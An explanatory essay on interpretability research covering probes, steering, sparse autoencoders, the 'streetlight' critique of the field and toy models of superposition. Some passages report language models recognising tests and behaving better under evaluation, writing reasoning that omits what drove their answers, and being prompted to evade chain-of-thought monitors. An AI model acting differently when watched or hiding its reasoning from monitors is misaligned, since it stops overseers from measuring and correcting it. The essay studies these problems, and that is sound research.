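# Sparse autoencoders and toy models: foundation of AI interpretability, or a case of the streetlight effect?

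## Looking inside a neural network: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computation inside it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They were motivated by safety, and hoped this would explain harmful behaviour in existing language models and perhaps help researchers foresee problems in future ones.

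From 2022, much of this research relied on toy models and sparse autoencoders. A toy model is a very small network that researchers train on an artificial task and can understand completely. These networks gave researchers ideas about how larger ones might store concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a large model's internal numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry will match one concept. The dispute is over whether years of work on both brought anyone closer to understanding the computation behind a dangerous model's outputs, such as those of a model that deceives the people who oversee it. Critics call the program a case of the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easy to look instead of where the missing thing probably is. Defenders answer that the work laid foundations, or that it gave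 researchers a way to see what they previously could not.

### A language model as layers of arithmetic

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most current models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the text. A stack of layers then changes these lists step by step (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers), and a last step turns the final list into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The whole computation uses only multiplication, addition and a few fixed functions. Training sets some of the numbers, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every word.

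A list of *d* numbers is also an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions, so researchers call activations vectors. The most important vector in a transformer is the residual stream, and each token has its own. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

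Attention layers move information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. They alternate with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which work on one token at a time. Leaving out some details, an MLP layer does this to the stream *x*:

$$x \leftarrow x + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the *d* numbers of the stream into a longer list, typically four times as long. Each entry in this list is a neuron. ReLU then replaces every negative entry with zero (many models use a smoother function to similar effect). Finally, $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the list back into *d* numbers, which the layer adds to the stream.

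The model's use of context comes entirely from the layers between the lookup and the scoring step. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a model without these layers. It can predict the next token only from the present one, so "Barack" makes "Obama" likely whatever the rest of the text is about.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, but far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. According to the same paper, the layers before layer 25 of a 50-layer model have about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. This mismatch is one reason to suspect that networks use superposition, which means storing more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions.

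There is also no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything, because rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Neurons were the natural place to start looking because ReLU acts on each of them separately, so a rotation would change the result.

### The cat direction

The simplest hope was that each concept would have its own neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found neurons that fitted this hope well, such as curve detectors. They also described a neuron that was polysemantic, meaning that it responded to several seemingly unrelated things: cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They proposed treating the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, as the basic unit, and looking for it along a direction,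 meaning any linear combination of the neurons in a layer. A neuron that represents a single concept is then the special case in which the direction runs along one axis.

The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which someone runs a model with three neurons on many texts about cats and averages each neuron's activation. If the averages are [0.8, 0, 0.35], the arrow from [0, 0, 0] to that point is a candidate for the cat direction. With a real model, researchers usually subtract the average activations for texts on other subjects, because otherwise the arrow would also include whatever all texts have in common.

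To measure how much "cat" there is in a new activation, we scale the arrow to length 1, which gives a vector *u* of about [0.92, 0, 0.40], then multiply each entry of *u* by the matching entry of the activation and add up the products. The sum is about 1.04 for an activation of [1, 0.2, 0.3], which lies mostly along the cat direction. It is only about 0.09 for [0.1, 0.9, 0], which points mostly elsewhere.

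A three-dimensional picture is misleading because real activations have thousands of entries, and a vector in a space that large can have a noticeable component along many directions at once. For example, the vector for a sentence about a vet's bill could have noticeable components along the "cat", "money" and "worry" directions.

### Linear probes and steering

Averaging is a rough way to find a direction. A linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with labelled examples, does it more carefully. For cats, the researcher labels texts as "about cats" or "not about cats", records the activation *a* for each, and fits a weight vector *w* and an offset *b* so that

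$$p(\text{cat}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the cat texts and near 0 for the others. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If *w* is ten times the vector *u* and *b* is −5, the two activations above get probabilities of more than 0.99 and less than 0.02.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many places in a network without influencing it. They preferred to judge a probe by its error on validation data, examples not used to fit it, because a layer can have so many activations that a probe memorises its training set, which makes its readings meaningless.

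A good reading shows only that a simple weighted sum can pick up the information at that layer. Alain and Bengio point out that a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one, because it computes everything from the earlier layer's output. Yet when they put probes into ResNet-50, another image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last stage they measured. The layers had rearranged the information already in the image into a form that a linear classifier can use.

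A probe can also miss what its training examples leave out. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor. A probe trained on the first kind of text could miss the other two. Researchers also have to decide what to look for before they can label any examples. SAEs need no labels, which was much of their appeal.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the direction. To test this, researchers use steering: they add or remove a direction in the activations partway through the computation, then let the model continue. Adding the cat arrow to [0.1, 0.9, 0] gives [0.9, 0.9, 0.35], and if the direction does what its name suggests, the text should drift towards cats. Removing the direction from [1, 0.2, 0.3] means subtracting the part that lies along *u*, which leaves roughly [0.05, 0.2, −0.12],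 with a reading of zero along *u*. A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model somehow, so a careful researcher also tries random directions of the same size.

Steering has had at least one serious use in safety testing, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

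That is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence that 8% is the true rate. Astral Codex Ten notes that in a similar experiment on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the suppression clearly had some effect, but nobody knows whether it removed 1% of the model's evaluation awareness or all of it.

### Baselines and out-of-distribution tests

In an invented example, a cat detector built from an SAE classifies 95% of texts correctly, while a search for the words "cat" and "kitten" gets 93% and a linear probe gets 96%. The word search and the probe are baselines, the simpler or less computationally demanding methods that a new method has to beat. For language models, one of the hardest baselines to beat is asking another model to read the text, without using the activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with prompting, steering, probing and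 reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only after these have failed.

The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of rival. A probe trained on English stories about pets might have learned to detect "furry" or "household animal" instead of "cat". Testing it on more stories of the same sort would never reveal the mistake, but testing it on veterinary papers or French poems might. Such a test is called out of distribution because its data differ systematically from the training data.

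It is hard to see how any other kind of test could be enough for a safety tool. Researchers who want a detector for deception can tell a model to lie and record its activations. But they mostly lack examples of a capable model deceiving without being told to, and they cannot assume that the activations look alike in the two cases.

### Why not just read what the model writes?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. People and other models acting as monitors can read this "chain of thought". Reading it takes little work and requires no theory of directions inside the network, but the text may leave out what actually produced the answer.

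*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) collects the evidence for that worry. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that when something in a prompt biases a model towards an answer, the model often justifies that answer without mentioning the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models that relied on a hint to the answer acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time.

Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, think that many people drew the wrong lesson from evidence of unfaithful reasoning. They argue that it turns up mostly on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without writing anything. On a hard task, the model needs the written steps to get the answer right, so the steps have to carry real information, and the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour probably involve hard tasks. This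 seems right, but they concede that the argument shows only that the information is in the text, not that a reader will understand it. They also say that their team is preparing for a time when monitors can no longer rely on written reasoning.

That time may be getting closer. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to the model's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. In the tests behind this finding, OpenAI explicitly told Astra to evade monitoring, and the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the company has seen no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text.

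Lindsey (2026) reports a similar trend at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. Models also already leave some relevant computation out of their text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the activations suggested that the model believed the situation was a test, though its text did not mention this.

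The case for looking inside a model is strongest for tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and the range of such tasks is growing. The same argument applies to any method that reads activations reliably, including a plain linear probe. Whether toy models and SAEs were a good way to develop such methods is a separate question.

### From 2020 to 2026

This line of research began with images. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In* to introduce their work on circuits in a vision model. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to language in December 2021, using transformers with at most two layers. Anthropic's work on toy models of superposition followed in 2022. Its researchers trained SAEs on a one-layer language model in 2023 and on a production model in 2024. Negative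 results came out in 2024 and 2025. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had spent the past year moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had also shifted its priorities, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

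## The streetlight charge, premise by premise

A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a few minutes, the policeman asks if the man is sure he dropped them there. The man says he lost them in the park but is searching under the streetlight because he can see there.

Streetlighting, the research habit named after this joke, means choosing problems because they are easy to make progress on, when the answer one needs probably lies elsewhere. Choosing an easy problem is fine if the answer is likely to be there. A man who searches the wrong street because he misremembers his route home is making a different mistake, since he didn't choose the street for its light.

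Streetlighting can be sensible for a while. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a man's keys are under the lamp and an 80% chance that they are in the park. An hour's search would have a 90% chance of finding them if they are under the lamp, but only a 5% chance if they are in the park, where it is dark. He should start under the lamp, because an hour there succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, compared with 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% in the park. If he finds nothing, the chance that the keys are under the lamp drops to about 2%. An hour in the park would now succeed about 5% of the time, which is better than a second hour under the lamp, so he should move to the park even though it is as dark as before.

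In research nobody knows these numbers, and people who disagree about streetlighting often just have different guesses about them. But the example shows that we should look at whether the searchers move on when the easy places are empty.

### Easy problems that are not streetlighting

Some researchers start with easy cases on purpose. Physicists worked out the hydrogen atom, which has one electron, before they attempted larger atoms. They could extend the equation for hydrogen to helium and see why it would be harder to solve. A researcher with a plan like this can name the next case and the result that would justify moving to it.

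Geneticists study fruit flies partly because flies breed quickly in bottles, which sounds a lot like the drunk's reason. What justifies the choice is that flies and humans inherited much of their genetic machinery from a common ancestor, and that biologists have checked many results from flies in other animals. Toy models have a weaker connection to large language models. Researchers train both with similar methods and often build them from similar parts, but the similarity may end there, so somebody has to check. (In AI safety, "model organism" also has a narrower meaning: a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it.)

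In an argument on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, a critic complained that interpretability researchers only look for things they already know how to recognise. Another participant answered that no topic is under the streetlight until someone builds the streetlight. That's true, and it is a real objection to the joke, in which the lamp can't be moved. But almost any research could count as building a streetlight if nobody has to say what the light is for. The participant's more useful point was that building one takes a specific effort. Researchers making that effort should be able to say what their work ought to reveal about the problem they care about, and should test it on that problem now and then.

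A researcher might spend two years lowering an SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. The error is easy to measure and keeps falling. This is lamp-building if the researcher regularly checks whether SAEs with lower error are better at finding hidden faults in a model, even if the checks go badly at first. If nobody checks, or if the checks keep failing and the work goes on unchanged, it is streetlighting, though the daily work could look the same.

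Whether work on a toy model is streetlighting also depends on how the researcher uses the model. A researcher who uses it to predict something about large models, and then tests the prediction on a large model, is not streetlighting, even if the prediction fails. A researcher who moves on to a second toy model because the first was pleasant to work with probably is.

### Wentworth's postmortem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) made the broadest version of the charge in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He wrote that in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, "the memetic competition has mostly been won by streetlighting". He meant that the ideas that spread best among researchers are about easy problems rather than the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives.

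He takes this claim mostly as given, tells readers that convincing doubters is not his goal, and links to older posts for the arguments about particular research plans. He instead explains how a field could end up this way.

In Wentworth's example, Alice spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when human overseers can't check. She comes to understand why it is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people left in it are working on things that produce results quickly, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Wentworth also notes that the easy things could still turn out to be the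 right things, so selection alone doesn't establish streetlighting.

Wentworth's second explanation is psychological. A newcomer called Carol sees the hardest part of a problem, has no idea how to begin, and turns to something easier without consciously deciding to. She justifies this afterwards, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which will then solve the harder problems. This may well describe some people, but it is hard to use as evidence. Wentworth says that someone avoiding a hard problem will always find another rationalisation, so a researcher with good reasons for working on an easier problem will look just like Carol. The story about Alice and Bob is easier to check because it predicts which projects survive.

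In later reviews below the post, one reviewer answered that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is people correctly prioritizing problems by how tractable they are. Another, more sympathetic reviewer found the idea of flinching insightful, but thought that people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great work without aiming directly at the big problem.

The postmortem, which some critics of SAEs cite, was not mainly a criticism of interpretability. In the comments, Wentworth agreed that most interpretability work was bad, usually because of streetlighting, but he thought the selection pressures in that area were "not too bad". He wrote that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems of alignment if it had about ten times more time than the world seemed to have. That complaint is about speed, and it is much milder than the post's criticism of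 the rest of alignment research.

### Rockets and money

Two months earlier, *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), by a LessWrong user called plex, offered a different reason for the popularity of interpretability. plex was surprised that the United States spent 4.4% of its federal budget on the space race at its peak, until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. plex argues that AI companies may similarly like interpretability because looking inside a network helps them find inefficiencies and build better products. Researchers, meanwhile, believe they are working purely on safety. plex grants that interpretability could plausibly help with moderately capable systems that then do alignment research for us, but calls the effort "highly disproportionate to how promising it is".

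The post's main example of such a benefit is Hyena, a more efficient language model design whose developers used interpretability benchmarks. That is thin evidence that such benefits explain where a whole field's money goes. One commenter replied that interpretability had not yet made any major contribution to AI capabilities that would not have happened anyway. The commenter thought people like the work because they can make progress, define projects clearly and learn quickly whether an idea works. The commenter also said that the field is looking for its keys under the streetlight, and that no commercial motive is needed to explain why.

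Others in the discussion pointed to careers, saying that interpretability trains people for ordinary machine-learning jobs and that AI companies know how to judge the results. plex later acknowledged these explanations but stood by most of the original argument.

The commercial explanation and the streetlight charge lead to different predictions. If companies paid for SAEs because SAEs improved their products, we would expect early practical successes. The next critic complains that there weren't any.

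### Casper's ten tests

On 5 May 2024 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper, which trained SAEs on the production model Claude 3 Sonnet, appeared later that month, and Casper reviewed it in *EIS XIII* (2024). He praised its "brilliant experiments" but thought it relied, like much earlier work, on "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept".

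A page on the prediction market site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, preserves the full wording of the tests. In shortened form, with Casper's probabilities and his verdicts on the paper, they are:

| Test | Probability | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People look at the inputs that activate a latent and judge whether they fit together | 99% | Yes |
| 2. Changing the model's behaviour with hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes |
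| 3. A cherry-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4. Fine-tuning a model through an SAE, with better results than standard low-cost methods | 20% | No |
| 5. Showing that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs through an SAE that never saw them in training | 20% | No |
| 6. Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data did contain | 25% | No |
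| 7. Finding and fixing a new fault that the SAE's training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| 8. Detecting anomalies without having seen examples of them | 15% | No |
| 9. Training a model to withstand disturbances to the SAE's latents | 10% | No |
| 10. Making arbitrary edits, not ones picked after looking at the latents | 5% | No |

A latent is one entry in an SAE's dictionary. Casper also wanted the SAE to beat a baseline on several of these tests. Test 6, for instance, would be useful only if the SAE could compete with simply screening the training data.

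Casper gave the paper a score of −0.74. This is the number of tests Anthropic met, 3, minus the number he expected it to meet, 3.74, which is the sum of the probabilities he gave for each test. He concluded that the paper had underperformed, but a gap this size means very little. If the tests were independent, his own probabilities implied about a one in three chance that Anthropic would meet none of the last seven.

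The list of failures is more interesting than the score. Anthropic did only what researchers had already done with smaller models, and it did not show that an SAE was better than another tool for a practical job. But the seven failures do not count equally. Casper said in advance that tests 4 and 5 would not really be interpretability even if they worked. Anthropic was also trying to find out whether SAEs work on a large model at all. One commenter pointed out that outside researchers could not test this themselves, though they could run some of the missing tests.

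Casper meant something narrower by "streetlight demo" than Wentworth did. A researcher might browse an SAE's dictionary, find a latent that responds to cats, turn it up, and show that the model now writes about cats. The demonstration is real, but the researcher chose the task after seeing what the tool could do. In a comment under *EIS XIII*, Casper proposed fixing a list of edits in advance, for example from earlier research on model editing, and trying to make them with an SAE. He also wanted comparisons with other ways of changing a model, though he admitted that fair ones would be difficult because training an SAE takes so much computing power.

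Casper went further and wondered whether Anthropic's approach was better explained by "safety washing", the use of safety research to improve a company's image, than by practical safety work. Commenters replied that Anthropic had openly said how much remained to be done, and that the worst exaggeration came from a venture capital firm, which had told governments that the problem was solved. Casper called these points basically fair. He also wrote, "I don't think that SAE research is misguided," but he objected to the missing tests.

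The Manifold market was on whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten within about a year, for a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025. That fits Casper's worry but is weak evidence for it. A "yes" would have required at least five of the seven harder tests, and the market's creator didn't review the literature, but invited objections and then presumed the answer was "no".

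### The four premises

None of these critics sets out the whole argument against toy models and SAEs. Put together, it has four premises:

1. **Target claim:** what researchers must understand is the cognition of models capable enough to be dangerous.
2. **Selection claim:** researchers in the program chose what to study, and how to measure success, because these choices gave quick, legible results.
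3. **Transfer claim:** success there does not carry over to the target.
4. **Displacement claim:** the effort would otherwise have gone to work nearer the target.

The charge depends on all four premises, and without any one of them a different, usually weaker, complaint is left. If the target claim is false, explaining today's models might be enough, and researchers could be looking in the right place. If the selection claim is false, researchers made a reasoned bet that failed, as happens in every field. If the transfer claim is false, the easy work was a route to the hard work. If the displacement claim is false, the program may have been useless for safety, but it didn't displace other safety work. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure of the whole charge.

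The target claim depends on the purpose of interpretability. If the purpose is to find out why a current model gives bad medical advice, for example, then the target is a current model. Evidence that models much like those already studied can cause serious harm would weaken the claim, while evidence that dangerous abilities bring new kinds of internal computation would strengthen it. Some critics hold a more extreme version of the claim, that language models are not minds at all and studying them reveals little about the systems that could kill everyone. That version would count against nearly all experimental safety research, so it can't be a reason to prefer another experimental method to SAEs.

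The best evidence on the selection claim would be a record of whether researchers chose their tests before they saw the results, and whether they dropped a measure such as reconstruction error when it stopped tracking usefulness. Repeated demonstrations with hand-picked latents count in favour of the claim, while risky predictions and a history of publishing failures and then changing course count against it. Evidence about individuals' motives matters less than it seems to, because in Wentworth's story Bob sincerely believes in his work and the selection happens through funding.

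The transfer claim is the easiest to test by experiment. It gains support if ideas from toy models fail in large ones, or if SAEs work on familiar data but fail out of distribution. Casper's test 7 is close to an ideal test for evidence against the claim. If an SAE exposed a fault that left no trace in the SAE's own training data, that would be strong evidence that the SAE had captured something general about the model. Casper gave this only a 5% chance of appearing in the 2024 paper, so its absence there is almost no evidence about whether it is possible.

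Displacement is harder to judge because it depends on what people would have done instead. Wentworth's own account weakens the displacement claim. He thinks most newcomers lack the technical background to make progress on the core problems, which he says requires roughly the level of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. Alice tried a hard problem and left technical research, and Bob would probably not have solved it either if he had given up debate. The argument from careers also weakens the claim, because someone who chose interpretability to prepare for a machine-learning job might otherwise have gone straight to the job.

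Displacement is more plausible between neighbouring kinds of research. People who could train SAEs could also have used the same computing power to train probes, build tests for misbehaviour or study how models generalise. Popular work also shapes what students learn and what funders look for in a proposal, which could push out unfashionable ideas even if no individual SAE researcher would have worked on them. To support the claim of displacement, a critic has to name an alternative and show that it was short of people or money while the SAE program grew.

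### The first replies

Defenders of the program usually begin with the value of quick feedback. People are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without experiments to check them, and theorists who work only on the deepest problems can spend years without learning that they are wrong, while an SAE researcher can find out in days. On this view, quick results are a reason to choose a problem, and the selection claim describes good scientific practice.

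This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks researchers should ignore tractability, but fast feedback helps only if it is about the right thing. The drunk can see almost at once that his keys aren't under the lamp, but this helps him only if he then looks elsewhere. Similarly, an experiment can quickly show whether an SAE reproduces activations well, but someone still has to connect that result to finding out whether a model is dangerous.

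Defenders have a better argument from the history of AI. For years, sceptics dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that had nothing to do with real intelligence. The story about unicorns that OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote in 2019 turned out to be a step towards general intelligence, though at the time it was unclear whether it was more than an amusing trick. One participant in the debate over Wentworth's post used this history to argue that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like an attack on it, and suggested that interpretability might be in a similar position.

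It might, but the same participant estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a big machine-learning conference were useless for building general intelligence, and somebody thought those were progress too. GPT-2 shows that we can't dismiss a line of research because its early results seem trivial, but it doesn't help us tell which trivial-looking results matter. Wentworth proposed asking whether a piece of work would still be relevant once the rest of the problem had been solved, by methods nobody can yet predict. That is a reasonable question, but very hard to answer in advance.

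The other common reply is that nobody can study models that don't exist yet. No model in 2022 had the abilities that worry critics most, so every experiment had to use a stand-in. This answers a general objection to stand-ins, but it doesn't explain why researchers chose particular ones. They could study a toy network or the largest model they had access to. They could pick demonstrations from a finished dictionary or, as Casper suggested, set the task beforehand. They could also train a capable model to have a hidden flaw and see whether a method finds it. The reply also gets weaker with every new generation of models, because a researcher in 2026 can choose stand-ins far closer to the target than any available in 2022.

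## Superposition: what the toy models showed

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to interpret a network one neuron at a time. Olah and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it responds to several unrelated things, rather than to a shared property that people overlook. Images optimised to excite the neuron showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not some subtle common feature. Other researchers revisited Olah and colleagues' interpretation in 2026.

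Neurons with several meanings make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them separately.

One neuron in a later middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal goes into several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggested that this mixing, which they called superposition, saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can still work out which is present.

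This was a guess based on a few circuits in one network. It is hard to test in a real network, because nobody has a list of the features the network is supposed to be storing.

### Made-up features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues got around this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by making up the features themselves. The input to their toy model is a list *x* of *n* numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then recover the original:

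$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature *i*. The product $W_i \cdot W_j$ is the amount of feature *j* that leaks into the reading of feature *i*, and it is zero if the two directions are perpendicular. Training adjusts *W* and the offsets *b* to minimise the error

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

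where the importance $I_i$ stands for how much a feature would matter to a real network's task. In one experiment the researchers used 20 features and 5 dimensions, and made each feature 30% less important than the one before.

When every feature was always active, the network gave each of the five most important features its own perpendicular direction and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important features. A version without the ReLU kept only the top five features at every level of sparsity.

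An even smaller network, with five features and two dimensions, is easy to draw. When the features are always active, it stores two of them at right angles. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores four in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

The reason is clearest for inputs with only one active feature, which make up nearly all the non-empty inputs when features are very sparse. If that feature has the value 1, the error is

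$$\sum_i I_i\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from features stored badly or not at all, and the second is the loss from interference between features. If $W_j \cdot W_i$ is negative, the ReLU sets the interference to zero, so it adds no loss. Without the ReLU, negative interference would add as much loss as positive interference, and storing an extra feature would never reduce the total loss.

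### Two features on one line

In the smallest case, two equally important features have to share one dimension. Each is active with probability *p* = 1 − *S*, independently of the other. When a feature is active, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

One option is to store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, with no offset. The single stored number is $x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only the first feature is active, the outputs are $x_1$ and zero, which are both correct. The outputs are also correct if only the second feature is active or if neither is.

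Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability *p*². Suppose $x_1$ is the larger. Then the first output is too small by $x_2$. The second output is zero, so it is too small by $x_2$ as well. The squared error is therefore twice the square of the smaller value. The smaller of two uniform random numbers has density 2(1 − *t*), so the average error in this case is

$$2\int_0^1 t^2\cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = 4\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac13$$

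and the expected loss is *p*²/3.

The other option is to give the dimension to the first feature and always guess the same value for the second. The best guess is the second feature's mean, *p*/2, and the loss is then its variance:

$$E[x_2^2]-(E[x_2])^2=\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}$$

At *p* = 0.1, dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.031, about nine times the 0.0033 from sharing. At *p* = 0.9, sharing gives the larger loss, 0.27 compared with 0.0975. The two losses are equal when *p*²/3 = *p*/3 − *p*²/4, which gives *p* = 4/7, or about 0.57.

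Sharing causes errors only when both features occur together. For rare features, the loss from sharing therefore shrinks with the square of *p*, while the loss from dropping a feature shrinks only in proportion to *p*. This matters for language, where many features are probably extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people who are only modestly well known, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. At *p* = one in a million, the loss from sharing is about a millionth of the loss from dropping.

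If the two weights can grow or shrink together, the crossover moves from 0.571 to about 0.582. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found a third arrangement when he solved the two-feature case exactly, without the offsets. When both features are common and important, the best weights can both be close to 1/√2, so the network stores roughly the sum of the features and can't separate them. If the features are equally important, the loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as for keeping one feature and guessing the other.

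Elhage and colleagues mapped this choice by training networks with many combinations of sparsity and relative importance. The best solution switched abruptly from one arrangement to another, which they compared to a phase change such as melting.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more room, the arrangements become more elaborate. The researchers trained networks to store up to 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and measured each feature's share of a dimension:

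$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes *i* itself. A feature with a direction to itself gets 1. In an opposite pair, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. With three directions at 120° to each other, the dot product of any two is −1/2, so each feature gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

The researchers varied the sparsity and found that these shares clustered at a few fractions instead of changing smoothly. Besides pairs and triangles, they found tetrahedra (3/4), pentagons (2/5) and square antiprisms, which fit eight features into three dimensions (3/8). Several of these shapes also solve the old problem of how electrons, which repel each other, arrange themselves on a sphere.

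The triangle works well because one active feature produces a reading of −1/2 for each of the other two, which the ReLU removes. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are only 72° apart, so an active feature produces a positive reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour, which the ReLU lets through. The trained networks used slightly negative offsets to remove these readings, and slightly longer vectors to make up for what the offsets subtract from the active feature.

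The researchers thought some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and might be specific to their toy model. Their caution seems right, because the neat shapes depend on the features being alike. When one of the five features in a pentagon was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and stored the rest as two pairs.

Correlations between features also change how the network arranges them. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions, while features that always occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room. If there isn't, the network may store only their sum. For example, if fur and ears always appeared together in a set of pictures, a researcher searching a network that stored only the sum could find a single "fur and ears" direction, although the data contained two features.

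Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the core results. Redwood also found that the boundaries between the arrangements look quite different with other activation functions. Superposition in these networks is therefore well established, but we can infer little about any other network from the exact point at which it sets in.

A network can store only a limited number of features this way. The number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, but several features are usually active at once, and their interference adds up. *Toy Models of Superposition* applies a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. At a fixed level of sparsity, the bound allows the number of features to grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Making features ten times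 rarer, from one input in 100 to one in 1,000, raises the limit by a factor of about 6.7.

### Storing is easier than computing

The networks described so far only store features and read them back. A language model also has to compute with them, so Elhage and colleagues trained another toy model to output the absolute value of each feature, and they allowed features to be negative. The simplest method uses two neurons per feature, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The network had 100 features but only 40 neurons, which is enough neurons for 20 features with this method.

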